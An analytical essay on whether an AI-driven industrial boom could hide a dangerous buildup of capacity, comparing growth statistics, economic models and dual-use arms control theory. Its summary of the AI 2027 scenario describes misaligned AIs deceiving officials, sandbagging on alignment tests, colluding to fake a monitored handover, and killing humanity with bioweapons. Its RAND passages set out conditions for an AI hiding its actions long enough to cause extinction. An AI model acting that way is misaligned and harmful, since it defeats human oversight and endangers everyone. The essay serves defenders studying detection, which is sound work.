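# Could a dangerous buildup hide inside an AI-driven economic boom?

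## The argument and the economy it assumes

In an AI-driven economic boom, AI and robots would let factories, power plants and data centres multiply much faster than they do now. Such a boom could hide a *buildup*, meaning an accumulation of productive or military capacity that could let its controller overpower others. A *defender* is any government, alliance or inspectorate that wants to notice a threatening buildup and stop it. Defenders can ordinarily learn a good deal by watching industry, but in a boom they might watch just as closely and learn very little, because a plant that will later make weapons looks like every other new plant.

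### Why factories give warning

Most ways of overpowering a country take a great deal of equipment. A force of drones or armoured vehicles needs assembly lines, and the lines need machine tools, metal, chips and electricity. Plants of that size are hard to miss because they give off heat, draw power, bring in lorries and hire people, leaving traces in satellite images, grid data, customs records and suppliers' order books. They also take months or years to build and equip, which gives the defender time to respond before the builder has the weapons.

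Let B be the time from the start of a buildup to a force large enough to win, D the time before the defender notices and believes what it sees, and R the time it then needs to respond by rearming, cutting off supplies or sending in inspectors. The defender is in time if D + R < B. If B is 36 months, D is 12 and R is 18, the defender has six months to spare. If recognition takes eight months longer, the response comes two months late, even if nobody hid any buildings.

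How long recognition takes depends on the *baseline*, the level and growth of activity the defender would expect if nothing threatening were going on. The defender looks for a *signature* against that baseline, meaning an observable trace that is more likely if capacity is threatening than if it is commercial. A line that fills artillery shells is a strong signature because there is hardly any commercial demand for shells, while a battery plant is a very weak one. Watching factories would give little warning of a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, with or without a boom, because neither needs a large plant.

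### The argument that a boom removes the warning

The argument runs as follows:

1. Legitimate industrial capacity is growing very fast. (A claim about the economy.)
2. Threatening capacity uses the same plants, machines, materials and energy as legitimate capacity. (A claim about technology.)
3. Turning civilian capacity to military use is quick compared with the time a defender needs to respond. (Also about technology.)
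4. Defenders recognise a buildup mainly by seeing activity that departs from the baseline. (A claim about observers.)
5. So a defender sees nothing unusual until the switch to weapons begins, and by then it is too late.

The conclusion depends on the claim about observers. A defender with inspectors inside every plant would have much less reason to care how fast the economy was growing.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group labels a rough note, offers one picture of what "very fast" growth could mean. Forethought uses *industrial explosion* to mean self-reinforcing growth in which AI and robots build more robots and factories. The natural measure of its speed is *doubling time*, the time a growing quantity takes to become twice as large.

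Even growth of that kind would hide a buildup only under certain conditions. Erratic growth gives better cover than steady growth, because if robot output reliably doubled every year, the defender would expect the doubling and would still notice an extra 10%. The defender's own factories also grow in a boom, so a force that would have been decisive at the start may be trivial five years later. A buildup is therefore easiest to hide when the amount needed for a decisive attack stays roughly fixed while the economy grows. The growth also has to be in the same industry as the buildup, since a rush to build data centres would hide extra data centres but not extra shipyards.

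A *dual-use* technology has both civilian and military uses. How well it can hide a military buildup depends on two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one, and *integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A technology gives the most cover when distinguishability is low and integration is high.

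*Conversion time* is the time a builder needs to turn a civilian factory or product to military use. Retooling a car plant to make armoured vehicles can take many months, even if both kinds of plant use the same presses and welding robots. Converting a warehouse robot that needs only new software takes as long as installing the update. Instead of converting a whole plant, a builder may be able to use *diversion*, which means taking part of a legitimate flow of goods or capacity for an undeclared purpose, such as one robot in fifty from a line that otherwise serves paying customers.

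### Who might be building

How well the claim about observers holds up depends a lot on who the builder is.

A state is best placed to hide a buildup because it controls its own territory, can turn inspectors away and can order private firms to cooperate. Those defending against it are mostly foreign governments, which have to watch from outside. Forethought argues that in a fast industrial explosion, the nation leading on AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. This could happen without a secret plan for spies to find, because a government might build for commerce and decide only years later to use what it built against other countries.

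A small group inside a company or a government is in a harder position, because it has to get the capacity past colleagues, auditors and courts, and on paper the plants probably belong to someone else. The defender may well be the group's own government or board. It would want to identify the *beneficial owner*, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, regardless of whom the documents name.

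The buildup could also be the work of a misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. It would legally own nothing and would have to work through people and firms. Forethought points out that many routes to AI takeover go through new physical infrastructure under AI control. One vehicle might be an *AI-run firm*, a company in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, whoever legally owns it. The humans in charge may be sincere, as in the scenario AI 2027, where the United States industrialises in the open while its AI deceives it about the aim. In that case, questioning a firm's owners or reading their mail would reveal an honest business plan and not the AI's aim.

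### Hiding a plant and hiding what it is for

Any of these builders could conceal a facility, such as an enrichment hall inside a mountain, or the purpose of a facility that everyone can see. The argument about a boom concerns concealed purpose.

When a facility is hidden, the defender has to search for it, and finding it is informative because an owner who hides a plant probably has a reason. If only the plant's purpose is hidden, there may be nothing left to find. The defender already has the address, the photographs and perhaps the company accounts, but can't tell whether the plant is ordinary business or part of a dangerous buildup, because both explanations fit all of that evidence.

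Satellite images can show that a data centre is being built, but not what it will compute or for whom. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports satellite tracking of US projects to power data centres with their own gas plants, which indicates that around one-fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building.

### The economy in late 2026

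Investment is the most dramatic part of the current boom. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up company figures and found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Some of that is for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI accounts for the surge. In the first estimate of the national accounts for the same quarter, as reported by Wiseman (2026) in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, US investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, compared with 12.7% for business investment as a whole.

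The new electricity demand from data centres is large, but modest relative to total world demand. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, around 3% of world demand, up from 485 TWh in 2025. In November 2026 it put the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000 TWh under its Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

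Total electricity use is growing far more slowly. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6% worldwide in 2026. Its *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts 5.5% for China and close to 2% for the United States, where air conditioning and industry contribute alongside data centres.

Robot numbers are growing more steadily. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that companies installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11%, which brought the working stock to 5 million. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%, about nine times as many as the almost 38,500 installed in the United States. The IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, an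 average increase of about 7% a year. Shipments of professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses or clean hospitals, grew faster, rising 24% to almost 250,000 in 2025, according to the IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). The world's factories still have only 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 workers.

The wider US economy is growing quickly for a rich country. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that output rose at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice the second quarter's 2.2%. Four weeks earlier, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) had put third-quarter growth at 3.4% in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Part of the upward revision came from business investment tied to the AI buildout. The revision equals only about 0.2% of the quarter's output, but it matters to a defender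 who relies on official statistics, because the baseline changed after publication in the sector where a dangerous buildup might hide.

Productivity has risen less than the investment figures might suggest. Output per hour worked in US businesses outside farming grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth in the third quarter alone was faster, at an annual rate of 3.6%. Manufacturing productivity grew 0.3%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

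### How far this is from the growth the argument assumes

The economy the argument assumes is a long way off, at least for factories. Doubling times are the easiest way to compare it with today's economy. If the latest growth rate g continues, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

| Quantity | Latest growth | Doubling time at that pace | Growth figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of data centres built for AI | more than tripled in 18 months | under 1 year | IEA |
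| Capital spending of four US technology firms | 84% over the year | 14 months | Fitzgerald |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres | 50% in 2025 | 20 months | IEA |
| Electricity use of all data centres | 17% in 2025 | 4.4 years | IEA |
| Industrial robots in operation | 9% in 2025 | 8 years | IFR |
| US economic output | 4.3% annual rate | 16 years | Brown |
| World electricity demand | 3.6% forecast for 2026 | 20 years | IEA |
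| US output per hour | 2.1% over the year | 33 years | BLS |

Forethought tentatively estimates that, with today's hardware and plenty of cheap AI to direct it, the number of robots would at first double about once a year. The actual stock is on course to double in eight years. To double it in one, factories would have to install 5 million robots on top of replacing worn-out ones. That is roughly eight times what they installed in 2025 and far more than any industry forecast.

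The productivity figures support the same conclusion. Before robots take over the work, Forethought expects a stage in which AI directs human workers, and it guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold. An early sign would be a jump in factory output per hour, and 0.3% is too small to count as one. This is weak evidence, though, because it covers one quarter in one country, and most new robots go to China.

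For now, there is little growth to hide a large diversion of factory equipment. A builder who wanted 100,000 extra industrial robots to set up an arms industry would need about a sixth of the number installed worldwide in a year, and more than two and a half times the number installed in the United States in 2025. Suppliers would notice an order that large, although a Chinese state programme could absorb it more easily than anyone else.

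Data centres are the exception. Their capacity is growing at something like the assumed pace, so a builder who wanted computing power for an undeclared purpose would already have decent cover. Even there, the boom helps the defender in one respect: it has made key inputs scarce, and sellers of scarce components tend to know who is waiting for them. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last through at least the end of 2027, and it reports that orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025.

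None of this is strong evidence against a later industrial explosion. Forethought expects physical growth to start after AI has sped up cognitive work, and to be slower, partly because even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to reach production in the millions. If that is right, we should expect sluggish factory figures in 2026. Robot growth would also probably have to pass through 20% and 50% a year before reaching 100%, so a defender following the IFR's annual count could see the development of a boom that might hide a buildup.

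## Scenarios and growth models of an automated economy

No economy has grown as fast as the argument requires, so we can only picture such a boom through scenarios and growth models. *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), one of the most detailed scenarios, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. In the "race" ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

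### How the race ending unfolds

The factories result from an arms race. By mid-2028 senior American officials rely on Agent-5 for advice, and it convinces the military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. China's leading AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones, where they waive red tape and an AI acts as central planner. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI come to work in the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses in every detail of building a factory.

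In *AI 2027*, most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and the rest makes consumer goods and weapons. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month, about 20 times the rate at which companies installed industrial robots worldwide in 2025. *AI 2027* estimates that the zones' capacity would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and that it doubles faster because they can trade with the ordinary economy.

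In 2029 the two countries agree to stop the arms race and replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. International monitors watch the changeover, but it's a sham, because the two misaligned AIs have made a bargain with each other and Consensus-1 carries it out. The zones keep growing as a peacetime project and spread around the world. By early 2030 they have filled large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into land where people live. A few months later it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread silently until almost everyone carries them, then a chemical spray triggers them and drones kill the few survivors.

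Almost all of this buildup happens in the open. Governments license the zones, investors fund them, and everyone knows that the robots could overpower humanity if the AIs turned on it. The buildup's purpose stays secret, as does the work on pathogens, which could fit into a few of the zones' many laboratories. The number of robots matters less for killing people than for keeping the power stations running afterward.

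The race ending therefore only partly supports the argument that a boom could hide a dangerous buildup. The arms race is the official reason for the zones, so commercial growth doesn't disguise the military buildup. Observers see a very large departure from the baseline but accept a false explanation for it.

Counting factories would also give a warning too late, because in the story the zones don't exist until 2028, and December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping control. The useful evidence appears earlier, inside the company. Tools for reading a model's internal activity detect content about deception and takeover in Agent-4. Agent-4 also performs better on some alignment tasks after researchers add random noise to it, which suggests it had been deliberately underperforming.

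### Forethought's arithmetic

*AI 2027* supports its growth rates with rough comparisons. For example, a modern car factory produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year, so perhaps a fully robotic economy could copy itself about as fast. Forethought makes more explicit calculations and divides the industrial explosion into three stages.

- **AI-directed human labour.** People still do the physical work. They might wear phones with cameras and microphones, which AI would use to advise each worker and reorganise whole factories.
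- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace the workers, and a network of factories can make everything needed for more such factories.
- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines do the building. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, so Forethought uses them to guess at a speed limit: fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks.

Forethought's estimate of roughly tenfold output in the stage of AI-directed human labour is an aid to reasoning rather than a forecast. It multiplies three guesses. Bringing ordinary manual workers up to the level of the best would double output, running every firm as well as the top firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs could double it again. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to ten. The guesses probably overlap, since top firms may produce more partly because they hire better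 workers, but AI direction might also push people beyond today's best.

Forethought estimates how quickly machines could make more machines in the robot stage. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital they used. If all that value were new physical capital, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

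Forethought puts less weight on a second calculation, which starts from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, as productively as a very good worker, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But doubling the robot population that fast would mean building factories in weeks, at great expense, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to one or two years. It then shortens the estimate to about a year, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought work, gets a payback time of six months from similar figures and notes that outside investment could make the robot stock grow faster than the robots' own earnings would allow.

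Growth would then speed up, because robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the stock grows eightfold in three years. The next three doublings take six months each, bringing the stock to 64 times its original size after four and a half years. Three more, at three months each, bring it to 512 times nine months later. If a government needs 18 months to respond, the stock would grow less than threefold in that time if the government began at the start, but eightfold if it began three years later.

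### What a sector table adds

Forethought treats industry as one lump of capital. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, breaks it up using input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. The tables show, for example, how much ore and electricity aluminium smelters use and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. The Bureau of Economic Analysis builds the American tables from a survey of businesses that the Census Bureau runs every five years. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The latest detailed set covers 2017.

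Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses these tables to find the fastest growth an economy could sustain if robots and computers did all the work and production methods otherwise stayed the same. The output of each good i has to cover every use of it:

x_i = Σ_j (a_ij + d_ij + g·b_ij)·x_j + c_i

Here x_j is the yearly output of sector j, and c_i is the amount of good i that households consume. For each dollar of output, sector j uses up a_ij of good i, needs d_ij to replace worn-out equipment, and must own a stock b_ij as equipment or buildings. To grow at rate g, the sector must add to this stock in proportion to g. The *Von Neumann growth rate*, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the largest g that balances every sector when consumption is zero.

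To illustrate with invented numbers, if a single sector uses up 50 cents of inputs and 5 cents of equipment for each dollar of output, 45 cents remain for expansion. If a dollar of yearly output requires 80 cents of equipment, the sector grows at a rate of 0.45/0.80, or about 0.56 a year. With continuous compounding, output doubles in ln 2 / 0.56, or about 1.2 years.

The results below are for plants that run around the clock, apart from realistic stops for maintenance and cooling. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

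| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy cost more | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Building and delivery take time | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Households consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Even in the slowest case, output would double in 2.2 years, compared with 16 years at the pace of US growth in the third quarter of 2026. Robot prices have little effect on the doubling time, because most of the delay comes from making things other than robots and computers. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that pays for itself in six weeks, far less than Forethought's five months. If robots and the computing to replace workers cost ten times as much, the doubling time for round-the-clock plants would rise only from about 0.9 years to 1.5.

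### The shift towards machinery and metals

The United States couldn't start growing at that pace straight away, because it makes the wrong things. Most of its output is services and consumer goods, and neither can build a factory. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares today's economy with one growing at the maximum rate:

| Sector | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
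| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4 |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16 |
| Primary metals, such as raw steel | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6 |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 6 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3 |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% | – |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% | – |

Prices would change a lot during such a shift, so Binder warns against taking the shares literally. The direction is clear enough, though, to suggest that a defender who watched only robots and data centres would miss most of the boom. The investment surge of late 2026, by contrast, is concentrated in data centres, which would make up about half a percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. A surge in orders for machine tools and steel would be better evidence that an industrial explosion had begun.

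From outside, the early years would look like a scramble. Binder expects investors to outbid one another for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, and idle factories would start up again. More people might work in factories, even though the investment is meant to replace them. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Electricity generation would grow more slowly than other key industries because it is already large and takes a lot of capital to expand, but it would still double in about four years and again in another two.

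Some of the usual signs of industry would later gradually disappear. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that mines and factories without workers need no offices, driver cabs or payroll systems. An automated plant would also hire very few people, whether it made tractors or missiles.

### Would an innocent boom look like a war economy?

An AI-driven boom would, to a large extent, resemble a wartime mobilisation. During the Second World War, governments converted car factories to make planes and tanks and redirected raw materials away from consumer goods. *AI 2027* models its robot zones on that conversion. Binder's fast-growing economy also moves resources from consumer goods into machinery and metals, and runs its plants around the clock, as in wartime. His model uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. War planners later funded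 work on them because they wanted to know how quickly industry could switch to making arms.

In a war economy the state is usually the main customer and households go short. An innocent boom could have many private customers and leave room for rising consumption. Binder calculates that if an economy reinvested half its output, both its size and the flow of goods to households would double every 20 months. Falling consumption would still be weak evidence of a buildup, because peaceful countries would also feel pressure to reinvest. If two equal economies could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large after two years.

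The turnpike theorem, a result in growth theory, implies that a buildup would be even harder to detect in its early stages. If a planner wants as much as possible of some product at a distant date, the best plan is to invest in the fastest-growing mix of industries for most of the period and switch to making that product near the end. The investments before the switch are nearly the same whatever the product, so someone who wanted an arsenal in ten years would buy much the same machine tools as someone who wanted consumer goods.

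The theorem is the best theoretical support for the argument about a boom, but it assumes a planner who can safely wait. A government that feared an attack, or a group that feared discovery, would want some weapons early. Buying them early would slow growth and make the buildup easier to detect.

### Could an AI stay hidden long enough?

The research organisation RAND was more sceptical in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and dispersed. It concluded that some people would probably survive even if all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads were launched. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people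 would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

The RAND team did not rule out every route. Several pathogens together might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

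According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled key physical systems, could keep going without human help, and could persuade people to assist it while hiding its actions for long enough to succeed. So the hiding needs to last only until the defender can no longer respond in time.

The strongest part of this case is that an AI would need to keep going without people. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's judgement that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" after enough deaths. An AI that wanted to outlive its maintainers would first need an automated economy. Nobody could overlook that economy, and it would take years to build. But noticing it helps only if defenders object, and in the race ending of *AI 2027* governments approve the construction.

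Of the routes RAND considers, the greenhouse-gas one is closest to a secret industrial buildup, and a boom would make it easier. Vermeer notes that a few hundred megatons of gas is less than the world's yearly production of plastic. If the gas were made over ten years, each year's output would be less than a tenth of today's yearly plastic production, or less than a hundredth of plastic production if industry had grown tenfold. A growing chemical industry could explain the plants but not their output, because nobody has a commercial use for hundreds of megatons of such gases.

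The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND asked the wrong question, because an AI could take control without killing everyone. The Netherlands, for example, had 9 million people and surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 in Rotterdam. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction at any speed it liked. This objection is right for the question of a dangerous buildup, since a builder only has to overpower others. RAND's estimates of what it takes to kill the last survivors therefore overstate how much capacity it takes before a defender should worry.

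### Slow diffusion and weak links

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, doubt that the boom will come anywhere near this fast. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their view that transformative economic and social effects will come "on the timescale of decades". Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint paper, separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Language models are an invention, and an AI code editor built on them is an innovation. Diffusion happens as people start to use such products and then adapt to them. A review in Jotwell, an online journal, stresses that much of this depends on slow, messy changes in society. In its example, a company that used a new model to build a better legal research tool would still have to persuade law firms to use it.

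If *AI as Normal Technology* is right, legitimate industry will grow too slowly to hide much of a buildup, and defenders will have decades to prepare. AI would also be much less likely to become a central planner. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, summarises the paper as predicting that people and organisations will keep most of the control, and that more and more of people's work will consist of controlling AI.

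Fast progress in the laboratory is consistent with this view. AI systems now produce original proofs that settle long-open mathematical problems, but on this account a proof is closer to invention than to diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor find it strange that disappointment with one model, GPT-5, won people over to their thesis, which doesn't depend on any single release.

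Binder replies that slow diffusion could delay an industrial explosion by a few years but not stop it. An AI worker would be more like a skilled recruit than a new kind of machine, so firms would have less to reorganize. Countries would also find it hard to keep restricting robots, because a country that allowed them would soon be much richer than its neighbours. This argument is persuasive for software but less so for factories, which still need land, permits and power connections. But Binder's conclusion can hold even if the delay is long. If the boom began in 2045 instead of 2030, defenders would have 15 more years to prepare but would still face the same problem.

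The economists Jones and Tonetti give another reason to expect slower growth. In their model, tasks depend on one another, so the weakest links limit total output. When they freeze the set of automated tasks, productivity growth falls dramatically, even though machines keep improving at the tasks they already do. Binder replies that automation frees people to do the remaining tasks. If humans had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. This argument holds only if adding workers speeds up the remaining task, which it wouldn't for something like waiting for safety tests to finish.

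### An AI with no need to hide

A simpler objection to the idea of a hidden buildup is that an AI trusted to run the economy has no reason to hide what it builds. Secrecy takes resources, and discovery could lead humans to switch the AI off. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 decides against an open coup for that reason and mostly follows the rules. It gets far more factories by asking for permission than it could have built in secret.

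The same reasoning applies to a leading state. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, and why twice a rival's output could be worth 30 years of technological advantage. They also consider why authoritarian regimes might do especially well at this stage, even after losing the race to AGI. A leading state could publish accurate production statistics and still become able to overpower everyone else.

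A small group would have more reason to use ordinary growth as cover, because its colleagues and its government would probably stop it if they understood what it was doing. It might not need weapons factories if it could take control of machines already in use. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

If the ordinary economy is itself the dangerous capacity, inspectors have no diverted machines to find. They would need to know what the AI, or the government in charge of it, intended to do, and factory data are poor evidence of that. Some parts of a plan would still have to be secret, such as the pathogens in *AI 2027*, but these parts may need only a laboratory.

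### What stories and models can show

A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent and reveal steps that a general argument skips, but it can't show how likely the chain is. Every added detail makes the exact story less likely. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, yet its authors warn that their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026. They compare guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The story is especially weak evidence about whether officials would detect a buildup, because its authors decided what the officials in it would notice.

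Growth models have a different weakness, which is that their equations don't supply the evidence about automation needed to choose among possible outcomes. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, surveys the possibilities that economists have identified, from a fall in the growth rate to infinite output in finite time. According to a comment posted with a Forethought podcast interview, Binder's work similarly shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely one is. Binder's calculation also assumes that robots can do every job in the supply chain.

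The models are more useful for ruling out false alarms. Binder's peaceful economy has night shifts, soaring metal prices and a sixteenfold rise in machinery's share of output, all of which would look like preparation for war. A defender who treated them as signs of a buildup would raise the alarm over every fast-growing country.

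## What makes military and civilian technology hard to tell apart

A peaceful boom and a preparation for war can produce the same economic totals, so a defender may learn more from particular products and plants. How much it learns depends on the technology. Anyone can tell a battleship from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain this difference and why states have managed to limit some dual-use weapons through arms control but not others. Their explanation is based on distinguishability and integration.

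### Four clues to what something is for

Vaynman and Volpe break distinguishability into four attributes:

| Attribute | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Warships carry heavy guns and armour | Dangerous microbes are microscopic, and many have peaceful uses |
| Development pathway | Yards build warships to order and merchant ships by mass production | The same plants enrich uranium for reactors and for bombs |
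| Deployment patterns | Missiles sit in silos, while space rockets stand on open launch pads | Pickup trucks with hidden guns drive among ordinary traffic |
| Speed of conversion | Civilian radars and rockets rarely meet the demands of air defence | A pickup truck needs only a gun mounted on the back |

The last of these is conversion time under another name.

The attributes can conflict, so Vaynman and Volpe weigh them case by case, without a formula, and score each technology high or low. The scores depend a lot on judgement.

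### Why an innocent owner might turn inspectors away

A defender who can't tell military from civilian technology could ask for a closer look, so low distinguishability alone doesn't protect a buildup. Integration, or how far the technology has spread through military and civilian life, affects what else the inspectors would see. Its two attributes are pervasiveness, meaning how many different tasks the technology performs, and marginal cost, since a technology spreads further when each extra unit is cheap. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately. Armies, for example, use artillery for many kinds of missions, but civilians use it for little besides avalanche control.

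If two countries agreed to limit armed drones, inspectors from one might visit a civilian drone factory in the other to check that it wasn't making them. They would also learn how the other country could produce military drones in a war and which plants to bomb or sabotage, and they might copy the design of a valuable power system. Inspectors at a nuclear plant would learn much less about the country's other forces, because nuclear facilities tend to be separate from everything else.

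Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between detection and disclosure is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security.

The trade-off also makes it hard to interpret a state's refusal to admit inspectors. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of states with something to hide would refuse, but so would 90% of innocent states. The defender would then learn almost nothing from a refusal. A lower rate among innocent states is more plausible for an isolated technology. If it were 20%, a guilty state would be nearly five times as likely to refuse as an innocent one, and a refusal should make the defender considerably more suspicious. The best cover for a buildup is therefore a technology that outsiders can't judge without inspecting it and that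 honest owners have good reasons not to show.

### The four combinations

High and low scores on the two properties give four combinations, each with its own prediction:

| Distinguishability | Integration | Prediction for arms control | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Best prospects, with many ways to monitor | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Low | Low | Modest prospects; states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | 6 | Nuclear technology |
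| High | High | Modest prospects; states watch from outside or restrict inspections | 16 | Warships |
| Low | High | "Dead zone": states need inspections and can't tolerate them | 5 | Drones after 2006 |

Nuclear technology is the encouraging case for a country trying to detect a hidden buildup. Most modern power reactors need uranium enriched to 3–5%, and the same plant can keep enriching it until it is suitable for a bomb. In 1967 a senior American official noted that governments could often locate nuclear facilities on their own, but usually couldn't find out what went on inside without inspecting them. Most governments accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but they didn't mention any risk to the rest of their defences. A plant with an ambiguous purpose can therefore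 still be inspected, as long as inspections don't reveal too much about its owner's other defences.

The dataset behind the predictions covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as vehicles for weapons. Five of them changed category over time, which makes 29 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe wrote a case study of each, and used the texts of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to check that they had not missed any technology that states had limited. They looked for signs that detection or disclosure had been the obstacle in negotiations. *Dual Use Deception* codes 23 episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it, five as neutral and none as contradicting it.

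That record is less impressive than it sounds because the same researchers scored the technologies and judged the outcomes, and because the predictions for the two middle categories are loose. For example, a failed attempt to limit missiles in 1964 and the successful nuclear inspections both count as strong support for the same prediction. Cars and pickup trucks count as strong support for the dead zone because no treaty limits them, although there is little sign that anyone wanted one. No treaty limited rifles before 1840 either, but Vaynman and Volpe code them as neutral because states had little to gain from limiting them.

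The better evidence comes from cases where officials described the trade-off themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle banned as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American space systems.

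Technology is at most one factor in whether inspectors get in, and politics also matters. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* introduces Vaynman's 2026 book, which argues that uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to reach agreements.

### Rockets on pads and missiles in silos

In the 1950s a space rocket and a long-range missile were often the same machine. The Soviet R-7 missile made its first successful long-range test flight in August 1957, and that October a modified R-7 put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit. The Americans used modified Atlas missiles to launch early capsules in Project Mercury, their first crewed space programme. Both countries tested missiles and space rockets at the same sites.

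By 1962 American intelligence had identified the major facilities of the Soviet space programme. But the military and civilian programmes shared boosters and launch sites, so identifying a facility didn't show what its rockets were for.

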